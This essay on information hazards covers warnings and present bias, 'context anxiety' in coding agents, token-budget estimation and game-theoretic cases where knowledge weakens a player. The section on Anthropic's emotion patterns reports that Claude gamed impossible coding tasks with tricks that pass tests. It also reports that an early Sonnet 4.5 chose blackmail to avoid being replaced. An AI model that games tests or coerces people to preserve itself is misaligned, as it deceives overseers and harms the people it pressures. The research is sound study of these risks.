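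The need to be believed limits how many people the warning can help. If the highest risk were 0.7 instead of 0.9, the average risk among everyone above 0.3 would be only 0.55, and people would ignore a warning given to that whole group. The doctor could then warn at most half of the patients whose risk is 0.4 and would have to let the others consume. This may be one reason why warnings aimed at a small, high-risk group work well. By contrast, many adolescents in one study thought graphic labels on cigarette packets showed only the worst case.

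Whoever designs the warning must also know how strong the reader's present bias is, and must want to help. A lobbyist for the product could choose the cutoff that deters the fewest people, and the warning might still seem intended to protect their health.

A person who can make a binding commitment doesn't need vagueness. They can learn q exactly and commit to consuming only if it is below 0.3, which also gives an average of 0.67. The advantage of commitment is greater when the information has other uses. Kuehn and Wambach argue in *Breakdown of Will and the Value of Information* that people may refuse a free genetic test because news of a serious illness could break their will. But refusing the test may also mean missing early treatment. If they could commit to their healthy habits first, they could take the test and keep both the habits and the chance of early treatment.

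Commitments can backfire. In *Willpower and personal rules* (2004), Bénabou and Tirole model people who judge their willpower by their past behaviour, and find that past external constraints reduce self-control. Presumably, someone who stayed sober because the drinks cabinet was locked has learned little about whether they can resist an open one. People can use personal rules instead, but these can become so rigid that they lead to miserliness, overwork or anorexia.

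## How knowledge of their limits makes language models give up

In September 2025 Cognition, a company whose coding agent Devin plans, writes and corrects software, rebuilt Devin around Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Cognition described Sonnet 4.5 as the first model to be aware of its own context window. As the model neared what it thought was the end of the window, it began summarising its work and making quicker decisions. Sometimes it cut corners or left tasks unfinished with plenty of room left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, though its estimates were very precise.

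Cognition called this "context anxiety", an informal name that doesn't imply the model feels anything. Anthropic had presented the same awareness of the token limit as an improvement, because a model that tracks its available tokens can manage its context better.

Cognition's remedy was to make the model overestimate its room. The company switched on a mode with a window of 1 million tokens but capped use at 200,000, about the size of the ordinary window, and the model went back to working normally. This suggests that the model took shortcuts because it believed it was short of room, not because it was, though the evidence is a report from engineering practice rather than a controlled experiment. The remedy probably also discourages the model from saving its work before it reaches the cap. Sonnet 4.5 wrote more notes for itself near the end of its window, and an agent that expects another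 800,000 tokens has less reason to write them.

Anthropic saw the same behaviour when it built software to keep Sonnet 4.5 working for hours. Compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a session with a summary so that the same agent can continue, did not stop it. Anthropic had to clear the whole context window and start a new agent with a written handover describing the state of the work and the next steps. These resets worked, but they made each run slower, more complicated and more expensive.

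### Giving up on solvable puzzles

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give up on tasks they have room to finish. It used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 12 disks need 4,095. The models had to write out every move, which let the researchers calculate the length of a full answer.

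Six models each received 30 problems at each of nine sizes, from 2 to 12 disks, and 1,585 of the 1,620 runs were usable. A separate language model read the reasoning in each run and looked for remarks that the full answer would be too long or impractical to write out. The researchers attributed a failure to context anxiety if the model abandoned the puzzle with such a remark, and to a lack of ability if it attempted a solution and got it wrong.

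| Model | Failures due to context anxiety (%) | Puzzles solved, all sizes (%) | Puzzles solved, 10 disks (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4 | 68 | 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3 | 64 | 5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6 | 66 | 7 |
| o4-mini | 19.7 | 74 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7 | 72 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1 | 61 | 3 |

Models varied widely in how often they gave up. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly ever did, yet it solved the fewest puzzles. Sonnet 4.5, the model that caused Cognition so much trouble, also rarely gave up here. A single puzzle is very different from a long coding session, so a model's score on the puzzles may be a poor predictor of how it behaves when coding.

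Igbinedion and colleagues suspected that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens a task needs. After each run, they showed the model its answer and asked how many tokens the answer had taken. The models overestimated by about 24 per cent in runs with signs of context anxiety and underestimated by 19 per cent in the other runs.

This supports the explanation less than it seems to. The models made these estimates after they had finished or given up, so the estimates cannot have caused the decision. The estimates also covered only the written answer, which the model could already see, and not the reasoning. A model might estimate the length of visible text badly and still forecast the length of an unwritten solution well, or the reverse. An abandoned answer is also usually short, so an error of a few hundred tokens is a larger percentage of its length.

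### Worry as a cause and as a symptom

Runs with context anxiety were 15.3 percentage points less accurate in a regression that controlled for average differences between models and between puzzle sizes. Among successful runs, those with context anxiety used about 2,300 more tokens, or 54 per cent more.

Neither the accuracy gap nor the difference in tokens shows that the worry caused the harm. A model may fail because it loses track of the disks and also write that the answer is getting too long. Part of the accuracy gap follows from the definitions, because a model that declines to write out the moves has no correct answer to score. The difference in tokens could arise because longer reasoning has more places for such a remark to appear.

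The researchers repeated the test with a second task, finding the shortest path across a grid with obstacles. Accuracy was again lower in runs with context anxiety. But this time the successful runs with context anxiety were shorter than those without it, so the extra 54 per cent may be specific to the Tower of Hanoi.

The detector of anxious remarks also made many mistakes. Three people labelled 50 of the runs. Judged against their consensus, the detector wrongly flagged about a fifth of the runs without such remarks and missed a fifth of the runs with them. The three people agreed with one another only moderately. Some flagged remarks may not have concerned a limit, because the detector's instructions also covered statements that a full answer would be impractical, and a model might leave out 1,023 moves because readers are unlikely to want them.

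On the largest puzzles, some of the worry about output limits was justified. Igbinedion and colleagues estimate that each move takes a Claude model about 25 tokens, so a solution for 12 disks would take about 102,000 tokens, more than its output cap of 64,000. They also report that Sonnet 4.5 solved 2 per cent of these puzzles, so one of the figures must be wrong. The same solution would take the other models about 53,000 tokens. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking had a cap of 60,000, which left little for reasoning if the cap covered that too. The puzzles with 10 disks are a fairer test because they need about 26,000 tokens from a Claude model and 13,000 from the others, well within every cap.

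The puzzle prompt did not mention any limit, and the models' expectations about length came from training. This is the experiment's most important gap for the study of information hazards, because it means the experiment never compares a model that has information about its limit with the same model without it. Cognition's workaround came close to making that comparison.

### Training without the worry

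If a model gives up out of habit, training should be able to change the habit without making the model more capable. Igbinedion and colleagues collected solutions from several models, kept only the correct ones without anxious remarks, and trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on the reasoning in them. To check that it had not just memorised move sequences, they trained it on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested it on odd ones. They trained a control model on all the correct solutions, including those with anxious remarks.

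| Puzzle | Runs with anxious remarks, before → after (%) | Solved before (%) | Solved after (%) | Solved by the control (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 disks | 5 → 2 | 96.7 | 96.7 | 93.3 |
| 5 disks | 28 → 12 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 46.7 |
| 7 disks | 63 → 34 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 0.0 |

The anxious remarks fell by about half or more, but accuracy barely changed. Out of 30 puzzles of each size, the trained model solved two more with 5 disks and one more with 7. At 7 disks, anxious remarks fell by 29 percentage points while accuracy rose by only 3.4, which suggests that most of the runs that had ended in giving up would have failed anyway. Persisting also used more computation, as the trained model now wrote up to 38,000 tokens before failing.

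The comparison with the control is more impressive, at least at 5 disks, where learning from anxious but correct solutions seriously hurt performance. The result is less clear on the smallest grids, which neither model had trained on. The trained model improved from 3.3 to 30 per cent, but the control reached 23.3 per cent, so most of the gain came from studying correct solutions of any kind.

The researchers selected the training examples by what the reasoning mentioned, so a model could learn from them to leave out remarks about length and still stop early. The longer reasoning after training suggests that the model's behaviour changed as well as its wording, but the fall in detected anxiety alone would not show this.

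### A pattern for "desperate" inside Claude

A model can cut corners under pressure without mentioning it in its reasoning, so some researchers have looked inside the model. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in Cognition's report. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each one. They then fed the stories back into the model, recorded its internal activity, and identified the pattern characteristic of each emotion. The model represents text as long lists of numbers, and each pattern is a direction in the space of those lists. Researchers can measure how strongly a pattern is present at any point. They can also add more of it and observe what changes, which they call steering.

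The patterns respond to more than emotional words. When a user said they had taken a painkiller, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker as the stated dose rose to a dangerous level, though only the number in the message changed.

In one long coding session, the "desperate" pattern became active when the model noticed how fast it was using its token budget. The researchers also set coding tasks whose requirements no honest solution could meet, such as adding a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. On these tasks, the pattern was weak at the first attempt, rose after each failure, and peaked as the model considered a trick that would pass the tests without solving the general problem. It subsided once the trick worked.

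To test whether the "desperate" pattern contributed to the cheating, the researchers steered the model on a set of impossible coding tasks. Adding the pattern made the model cheat more often, and adding "calm" made it cheat less. This is better evidence of a cause than the Hanoi regression, because the researchers changed the model's internal state themselves. But a model may cheat on an impossible task even when it has plenty of tokens, and the researchers only observed the pattern becoming active as the token budget shrank. Steering a model that is short of tokens on a task it can finish would test context anxiety more directly.

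Another Anthropic experiment involved a deadline, this time for an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5. Acting as an email assistant, the model learned that another system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The "desperate" pattern spiked as the model reasoned that seven minutes remained and chose blackmail. It did so in 22 per cent of such scenarios. Steering with "desperate" raised that rate, while steering with "calm" lowered it. Weakening "nervous" or moderately strengthening "anger" also increased blackmail.

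When the researchers weakened "calm", the model cheated with outbursts in capital letters. Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating by just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. A detector that looks for anxious remarks, like the one in the Hanoi study, would miss these cases. Anthropic warns that training a model not to express these states might teach it to hide them, and suggests monitoring the patterns directly.

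*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) disputes Anthropic's use of the name "functional emotions" for these patterns. It argues that they alter the model's output but do not reorganise its attention, decision speed and motivation the way an emotion does in an animal. Neither this dispute nor the question of whether models can suffer affects the hazard, which depends only on whether the model's work gets worse.

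### A true limit and a false estimate

An agent deciding whether to continue a task has to compare the tokens it has left with the tokens it needs to finish. If it has 60,000 left and needs 50,000, but overestimates the need by 24 per cent, it expects to use 62,000 and gives up on a task it could have finished. Cognition found an error in the estimate of tokens left. An agent that thinks it has only 45,000 left will abandon the same task even if it correctly estimates how many it needs.

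The opposite error, underestimating how many tokens a task needs, wastes effort. If the task needs 70,000 tokens and the agent's estimate is 19 per cent too low, it expects to use 56,700, continues, and runs out of tokens before finishing.

In each case the limit is real, and knowing about it would help an agent whose estimates were accurate. A false estimate would do no harm to an agent that knew of no limit, because the agent would have nothing to compare it with. Context anxiety therefore requires both knowledge of a limit and a false estimate. The agent weighs the information wrongly, but its preferences don't have to change, as they do in people with present bias.

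Whether such an agent should know its limit depends on how often its tasks fit. Suppose a finished task is worth 10 units and an attempt costs 3, whether or not it succeeds. An agent unaware of the limit attempts everything. One that knows the limit gives up at the outset on a share d of the tasks that don't fit, which saves 3 units each time, but also on a share a of those that do, which loses 7. If a fraction p of tasks fit, then

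value of knowing the limit = 3(1 − p)d − 7pa

If an agent spots half of the impossible tasks (d = 0.5) and wrongly gives up on one possible task in twenty (a = 0.05), the value of knowing its limit depends on how many of its tasks fit. When half fit, the knowledge is worth 0.75 − 0.175, or about 0.58 units per task. When nine in ten fit, it is worth 0.15 − 0.315, a loss of about 0.17 units per task, even though the agent's judgement is the same. Cognition's sessions had ample room left, so they were presumably of the second kind.

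### Agents that give up too late

Other experiments suggest that models more often make the opposite mistake. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B on a box-pushing puzzle, questions that required searching, software repairs and managing a simulated warehouse. They recorded each run without a budget, then replayed it step by step to the same model. At each step, they showed the model how much it had used so far and asked how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible.

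On all four kinds of task, all five models underestimated how much more they would need more often than they overestimated it. In runs that ended in failure, they still called the task feasible more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget. Models also guessed too low in the Hanoi runs without signs of anxiety, though they were asked for different estimates in the two studies.

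Giving up can therefore be useful. Lin and colleagues calculated the effect of stopping a run as soon as the model declared the task impossible. Depending on the model, this would save 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens spent on failed runs and lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant would save the most, but it also raised the most false alarms, at 6.6 per cent of the steps in runs that went on to succeed. Opus 4.7 would save the least and raised the fewest false alarms, at 2.2 per cent.

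These savings favour having one copy of the model do the work while another tracks the budget and decides when to stop. They do not show that an agent works better when it knows its budget, because the models gave their estimates in separate replays, so the estimates could not make them rush or cut corners.

Better estimates would remove the hazard at its source, but they are hard to teach. After training on the box-pushing puzzle, a model with 7 billion parameters could tell feasible from impossible runs about 90 per cent of the time, up from 25.5 per cent. But its ranges for how much more it would need contained the true figure only 47 per cent of the time. Trained models kept between 17 and 36 per cent of their score on a different task. Models that are better at a task also do not always estimate better. On the search questions, Opus 4.7 succeeded more often than Sonnet 4.6 (75.8 against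 71.1 per cent), but its ranges were right less often (23.1 against 36.5 per cent).

### Newer models

The models in the Hanoi study all date from 2025, and at least one developer found that the problem soon faded. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped wrapping up early, so Anthropic's engineers could drop the resets and let one agent complete a whole project using only compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight". A workaround for context anxiety can stay in place after the behaviour it was meant to correct has faded, wasting time and tokens.

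The evidence for late 2026 is indirect. Anthropic's promotional article *Working at the frontier* presents Cognition, which had reported the problem, as trusting Claude Fable 5 to work through the night. The model would be hard to trust with long unattended runs if it kept stopping early, but a customer's endorsement doesn't measure how often that happens.

Anthropic has gone back to telling models about their limits. Its *Task budgets* describes a feature for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and other models that shows the agent a countdown of the tokens left for the whole task, so that it can do the important work first and finish in an orderly way. One example gives Claude Opus 5.5 a budget of 64,000 tokens to review a codebase and propose how to reorganise it. With the countdown, the model doesn't have to guess how many tokens it has left, which Cognition reported a model getting wrong.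 The model still has to estimate how many tokens the task needs, and the budget is only advisory, so a developer who sets it too low could make a capable agent stop early unnecessarily.

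## When being informed weakens a bargaining position

Being informed can hurt an agent even if it judges its own limits correctly and keeps to its plans, because other people react to what it knows. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) argued that complete information, skill, good communications and freedom of choice are not always advantages in a conflict. A person with fewer options can sometimes get more from an opponent.

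In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who sees the bet knows that he won't pay that price. The bet is a commitment, an act by which someone removes or penalises some of their own later options. It is credible because the buyer would lose by breaking it.

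Ignorance can serve as a commitment, because a person who lacks the information needed to use an option can't take it even if they later want to.

### The blindfolded driver

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Each player has a strategy, which is a plan for every situation that might arise in the game. Each player also receives a payoff, a number for how much they value the outcome. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against the others' strategies. In an equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others', so no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy.

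In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. The payoffs might be as follows, with the first driver's number first in each pair.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| First driver goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In a game of chicken, the best response to a driver who goes straight is to swerve, because losing has a payoff of −1 and crashing has a payoff of −10. Each driver therefore wants to convince the other that they will go straight. A promise isn't convincing, because a driver who can see the other car coming would still prefer to swerve at the last moment.

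Bostrom suggests that a game theorist might play chicken blindfolded. Without knowing how far away the other car is, the driver can't reliably swerve in time. An opponent who sees the blindfold and would rather lose than crash has to give way, so the blindfolded driver wins 1. Without the blindfold, the driver could see when to swerve, and the opponent could again hope to win.

This works only if the opponent notices the blindfold in time and hasn't put one on too. Two blindfolded drivers will probably crash. Schelling's buyer faces a similar risk, since the seller may already have made a binding commitment to accept no less than $19,000.

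Schelling also describes a motorist at a busy junction where a policeman is directing traffic. If the motorist plainly sees the signal to stop and drives on, the policeman has to ticket him to protect police authority. If the motorist avoids looking and takes a right of way that isn't his, the policeman may think him merely stupid and carry on with more pressing work. Schelling notes that children are skilled at avoiding a parent's warning glance for the same reason.

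### The envelope game

Ignorance can also win trust. Suppose someone asks a friend for a lift to a shop. The friend might agree at once, or first ask how far it is and how long the wait will be. *To know or not to know?* (2015) uses this example and argues that looking into the exact payoffs suggests deliberation, which an observer may take as a sign of selfishness.

Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015) analyse such situations with the "envelope game" in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*. A version with a helper and a partner has four steps.

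1. Chance sets the cost of helping at 1 or 5 and seals the figure in an envelope. Both players know that the cost is high with probability 0.4.
2. The helper opens the envelope or leaves it shut, and the partner sees which.
3. The partner accepts or refuses the helper. A refusal ends the game, and both get 0.
4. An accepted helper either helps or backs out. Helping gives the helper 4 minus the cost and gives the partner 1. Backing out gives the helper 1 and costs the partner 3.

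Working backwards from the last step shows what each player should do. A helper who has seen a low cost gets 4 − 1 = 3 by helping, which beats 1 for backing out. A helper who has seen a high cost would get 4 − 5 = −1 by helping, so backs out. The partner can predict this and expects 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from a helper who has looked. The partner therefore refuses, and the helper gets 0.

A helper who hasn't looked has to rely on the average cost, which is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6. Helping is worth 4 − 2.6 = 1.4 on average, more than the 1 from backing out. The partner can therefore count on help whatever the cost turns out to be, and accepts. The helper's expected payoff is 1.4 if the envelope stays shut and 0 if it is opened, even though opening it is free.

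With these payoffs, ignorance pays when the chance of a high cost is more than ¼ and no more than ½. At ¼ or below, backing out is rare enough for the partner to accept a helper who has looked. Above ½, even a helper who hasn't looked would rather back out, so the partner refuses everyone. More generally, let b₁ be the value of helping to the helper before costs and d₁ the helper's payoff from backing out. Let b₂ and d₂ be the partner's payoffs when the helper helps and backs out. If q is the chance of a high cost, ignorance pays when

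b₂ ÷ (b₂ − d₂) < q ≤ (b₁ − d₁ − low cost) ÷ (high cost − low cost)

provided that a helper who looks would help at the low cost and back out at the high one. The range is widest when backing out hurts the partner badly but gains the helper little.

In two games out of five, the uninformed helper loses 5 and ends up with −1. Hilbe and colleagues point out that such sacrifices can be part of a self-interested strategy, because the helper has to make them to be accepted in the other games. Someone who saw only the last step might mistake them for altruism.

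People and animals rarely reason backwards through a game tree, so Hilbe and colleagues also tested whether the habit could spread by imitation. They simulated 100 players in each role, who mostly copied players in the same role with higher payoffs and occasionally switched to a random strategy. At the start, the first players always defected (the equivalent of backing out) without looking, and their partners always refused them.

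In this version, the temptation to defect varied instead of the cost of cooperating. The theory predicted that ignorance would be an advantage when the chance of a low temptation was between 25 and about 71 per cent. When the chance was 10 per cent, partners went on refusing nearly everyone. At 40 per cent, the first players quickly learned to cooperate without looking, and their partners learned to accept them. At 80 per cent, the first players looked, and cooperated only when the temptation was low.

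The simulations matched the theory over a wide range of payoffs, but only when success strongly influenced whom players copied. When it had little influence, every strategy stayed about equally common. The model also assumes nobody can look inside the envelope and pretend they haven't.

### Why Good's theorem survives

None of this refutes Good's theorem, because the theorem's independence condition fails here. In the envelope game, the partner refuses a helper for having looked, so looking changes the helper's prospects.

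Philosophers call this act-state dependence, meaning the probability of a relevant fact depends on what the agent does. It can also occur without another player, as when Costello used up the match by testing it.

Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* discusses a game devised by the economist Martin Osborne, which can be pictured as an investor dealing with a manager. The manager chooses between a steady project and two speculative ones. The market is equally likely to favour either speculative project, and the one it doesn't favour will fail. The investor doesn't see which project the manager picks and must decide whether to commit fully or hold back. The table lists the investor's payoff first and uses one of the values that Osborne's example allows.

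| Manager's project | Investor commits fully | Investor holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Speculative, favoured by the market | 0, 3 | 1, 1.5 |
| Speculative, not favoured | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

A manager who doesn't know which way the market will go does best with the steady project. It pays the manager 2 if the investor commits, whereas a blind guess between the speculative projects pays 1.5 on average. The investor can see this and commits, so both get 2. A manager who knows which project the market favours will always choose it. An investor who knows the manager is informed will hold back to avoid getting 0. The manager then gets 1.5 and the investor 1, so both are worse off.

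The manager's payoff depends on what the manager knows and on what the investor believes about it.

| | Investor believes the manager is uninformed | Investor believes the manager is informed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manager is uninformed | 2 | 1 |
| Manager is informed | 3 | 1.5 |

The informed manager does better in both columns, as Good's theorem implies when the investor's behaviour is fixed. The loss comes from the change in the investor's belief. The manager can't avoid this loss by privately deciding to ignore the information, because the investor would still expect the manager to use it.

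Osborne concludes that more information can never hurt a person who decides alone, but can hurt a player when others know that the player has it. Wheeler agrees about the player, but argues that more information can also hurt a person who decides alone if that person works with a range of probabilities.

Wheeler connects Osborne's game with George Akerlof's study of the used-car market. A dealer knows which cars are bad, and customers know that the dealer knows. Customers who are afraid of paying a good car's price for a bad one may refuse to buy, so the dealer loses sales because of this knowledge. Dealers can remedy this by informing customers through certification and warranties. Another remedy would be to make dealers as ignorant as their customers.

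### Secret knowledge and visible ignorance

The usual argument that information can hurt a player compares two separate games, one in which the player is uninformed and one in which the player is informed. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects that everyone in the second game also knows that the player is informed, so more than one person's knowledge has changed. Neyman instead places both situations inside a single larger game, changes only what one player knows, and proves that this player can't be worse off at equilibrium.

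In Osborne's game, Neyman's comparison moves down a column of the second table, while the harmful change also moves across it. Information therefore does no harm of this kind if nobody else knows or suspects that the player has it, and ignorance protects a player only if others can see it.

In the envelope game, a helper who secretly looked and was still accepted would help at the low cost and back out at the high one. That helper would average 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, compared with 1.4 for a helper who doesn't look. If the partner couldn't see whether the envelope had been opened, every helper would want to open it. The partner would expect this and refuse them all, including any who had left it shut.

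In Osborne's game, the manager does worst when they are uninformed but the investor doesn't believe it. They get only 1, less than an informed manager gets from a wary investor. Someone who can't prove their ignorance is therefore usually better off accepting the information.

*Strategic Ignorance and Information Design* (Taneva and Wiseman, 2025) studies players who can publicly refuse information that someone else wants them to have. In its example, a government agency needs one of two internet systems but lacks the expertise to know which. It publishes a report on its operations, and bidders can use the report to work out which system it needs. A small company can invest in advance in either system or in neither, while a large company decides only whether to bid high or low.

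If both companies read the report, the small one invests in the right system, which would let it bid low. The large company's best response is also to bid low, and each company gets a payoff of 1. If the small company publicly refuses to read the report, it finds investing blindly too risky, so it invests in nothing and plans a high bid. The large company can now bid high too, and each gets 2. The agency then gets neither the low bids nor the right system it wanted.

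The refusal has to be visible and irrevocable. The small company could ensure this by submitting its bid before the report comes out, or immediately afterwards. If it merely said that it wouldn't read the report, it could still read it later, and the large company would have no reason to change its bid.

Taneva and Wiseman prove that the option to refuse information can leave every player with a lower payoff, even when the person supplying it wants the players to do as well as possible. A player might gain by refusing information while the others accept it, so the supplier may have to replace the most helpful messages with less helpful ones that everyone is willing to read.

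People find it hardest to prove ignorance of something they once knew. Schelling observes that no player can persuasively commit to forgetting something, but that a mediator can keep information from the players in the first place. For example, two parties can each give a mediator their offer and learn only whether the offers are compatible. Schelling adds that the mediator could be a computing machine.

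Institutions can also keep part of themselves ignorant. A government's statisticians want accurate figures for people's incomes, but people have a reason to understate them if the tax authorities will see the answers. Schelling notes that governments therefore look for ways to guarantee that the statistical agency won't share the figures with the tax agency. Similarly, companies give trade secrets to a statistical bureau that has committed to destroying the individual records once it has computed the averages.

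### Which games allow the effect

The effect occurs in a range of games. *'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and Zamir, 1997) gives examples in which information helps both players, helps only the one who receives it, helps only the one who doesn't, or hurts both. Information can hurt players even in coordination games, where they want to match each other's choices and shared information should make this easier.

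Extra information can't weaken a player's position in a zero-sum game in which the players share common beliefs. Whatever one player gains in such a game, the other loses, so the opponent has no cooperation to withdraw when the player learns more. The player can also ignore the new information and still guarantee as much as before. In two-player poker, for instance, seeing one of the opponent's cards can't lower a perfect player's average winnings, even if the opponent knows the card has been seen.

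The partner in the envelope game and the investor in Osborne's game can both hurt an informed player by withdrawing cooperation. Most bargaining is similar, since buyer and seller disagree about the price but both may lose if there is no sale. Bassan and colleagues find that even a small departure from zero-sum payoffs or common beliefs can give a player a reason to reject information.

An experiment with people shows that shared ignorance can sustain cooperation. In *Strategic ignorance in repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments*, Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues had pairs play a prisoner's dilemma several times. Each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection. When players know which round is the last, they have no future cooperation to protect in that round, and cooperation usually drops as it approaches.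 Pairs who didn't know when the game would end avoided this drop.

When neither player can tell whether it has become safe to defect, each player's ignorance protects the other as well as themselves. *Does staying informed help us cooperate*, an article from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA), describes later simulations in which ignorance of a game's current state could also benefit cooperation. Hilbe and his colleagues at ISTA went on to study which games have this property.

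### "Smart losers" and readable programs

In the computer engineer Wei Dai's "smart losers" example, everyone knows which players are "smart", and these players end up worse off than the "normal" ones. The harm comes from other players knowing about the smart players' extra knowledge, rather than from the knowledge itself. A smart player can therefore avoid the harm only if it can hide that it has this knowledge. A program may be unable to do so if other players can inspect it or already know its abilities.

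A game of chicken between two programs shows how being informed could weaken a bargaining position. Suppose one program can read the other's code before it chooses, and both programmers know this. The second programmer can write a program that always goes straight. The program that can read code will see this and swerve, because its only alternative is a crash. The more capable program therefore gets −1, and the simpler one gets 1. Always going straight would be much riskier against an opponent that couldn't read code.

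*Information geometry of noncooperative games* (2013) makes the general point that in a game that favours whoever moves first, seeing the first player's move hurts the second player. The program in this example could protect itself by not reading its opponent's code, but only if the opponent's programmer knew that it wouldn't. It could also have a fixed policy of going straight against any program written to exploit it. That policy might deter programmers from writing such programs, but it would cause a crash whenever deterrence failed.

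Ignorance is in some ways easier to prove for software than for people. The operator of a language-model agent can record everything that enters the agent's context window and show that a certain figure was never there. The operator can also delete a document from the context or start a new copy of the agent that never receives it, neither of which is possible with a person who has read the document.

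An imperfect log can still work. Suppose it reveals a fraction k of secret looks in the envelope game and never raises a false alarm, and the partner refuses any helper it exposes. Looking secretly is then worth 2.2 × (1 − k) on average, which is less than the 1.4 for honest ignorance if k is above about 0.36. A log that caught only two in five secret looks would therefore make ignorance the better choice, and the partner could trust a helper with a clean log.

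In practice, several things could make such a proof fail:

- The agent may have learned the fact in training. A log of its inputs wouldn't show this, and nobody can simply read the fact off the model's internal settings.
- It may have saved the fact in notes outside the context window during an earlier task.
- The operator may have edited the log, shown the log of a different copy, or let another copy look and pass on only a recommendation.
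- An agent with a web browser may look the fact up after the other side has checked the log, so the proof also has to cover what the agent can still reach.

Showing the whole log could also reveal things the operator has good reason to keep private. A program could instead act like Schelling's mediator, searching the log for the fact in question and reporting only whether it found it. Both sides would have to trust the program and the completeness of the log.

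A buyer's simplest protection may be to keep the damaging fact from the agent. Schelling's house buyer could authorize a purchasing agent to pay up to $16,000 without mentioning that the house is worth $20,000 to him. The seller can't persuade the agent to reveal or use the higher figure. But a seller who knows that the buyer can raise the limit with a single message may wait for him to do so. Schelling's own version avoids this problem because a board of directors sets the agent's limit and can't meet again for several months.

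This protection can also lose the buyer the house. If the seller will accept nothing below $17,000, a sale at $18,000 would benefit both sides, but an agent with a firm limit of $16,000 can't agree to it. The limit gets the buyer a better price only when the seller can go as low as $16,000.

Readable records also make knowledge harder to keep secret. An agent with the buyer's true valuation in its instructions might bargain well against a seller who doesn't know it is there. A seller who could read those instructions could hold out for almost $20,000. Such a seller may do more harm than the investor in Osborne's game, because the seller learns what the information is as well as that the agent has it.

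An experiment to measure this hazard in language models would have to vary what an agent knows separately from what its counterpart believes it knows, as in the table for Osborne's game. Giving one agent more private information and comparing prices would mix the two effects, and could also confuse them with a model's other weaknesses, such as a tendency to anchor on a figure in its instructions or blurt it out. Bargaining with a counterpart that doesn't adjust to what the agent knows could reveal those weaknesses but not the strategic harm, which occurs only when the counterpart reacts.

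## Threats that reach only those who know of them

In the bargaining examples, an informed player loses because others withdraw their cooperation. A blackmailer, by contrast, needs the target to know about the threat, because otherwise it can't change what the target does. Schelling's example is a parent who says "Stop crying or I'll give you something to cry about" to a child crying too loudly to hear.

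He finds another case in Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*. Angelo plans to execute a prisoner and has no reason to torture him. When the prisoner's sister comes to plead for his life, Angelo demands that she sleep with him and threatens to torture her brother if she refuses. Torture becomes useful to Angelo only once someone who cares about the prisoner can hear the threat.

### Becoming unreachable

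People can therefore protect themselves by becoming hard to reach. A racketeer can't sell protection to someone who is never at home, and a kidnapper can't expect a ransom if he can't contact the victim's family. Schelling suggests a law that would immediately confine the friends and relatives of anyone kidnapped, though he admits it may be impractical. Criminals can't tell a witness in custody what false testimony to give. Trade negotiators whose instructions cover only cheese and cars can't respond to a threat about any other tariff.

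Being out of town protects the target of a threat only if the sender knows, before he commits himself, that the message won't arrive. Otherwise he may make the threat, get no response and carry it out, leaving both sides worse off. For this reason, Schelling advises soldiers facing a riot to avoid catching anyone's eye and not to blush at jeers, so that the crowd can see that its threats aren't getting through.

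Once a threatener has committed to a threat, reading the letter can help the target, who can then choose whether to pay. The harm arises earlier, from the threatener's expectation that the target will read it. Good's theorem doesn't rule out this harm, because the threatener acts differently when the target can be reached.

### Refusing to pay

Another protection is to hear threats but be known never to pay. *The Blackmail Equation*, an online account of a model by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a Countess and a Baron who have had an affair. Each would lose 100 units if it became public, and the Baron can demand 10 units from the Countess for his silence. If she takes his plan as fixed and responds in the way that is best for her, his best plan is to reveal the affair unless she pays. She pays, so he never has to carry out the threat, and the harm it would do him doesn't matter.

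The table extends the example to show the Countess's payoff from each way of dealing with threats, assuming that the Baron carries out any threat he makes.

| | Baron knows what she will do, and threatens only if it profits him | Baron expects her to pay, rightly or wrongly | Baron will reveal the affair unless paid, whatever he expects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She hears threats and pays | −10 | −10 | −10 |
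| She cannot hear threats | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| She hears threats and never pays | 0 | −100 | −100 |

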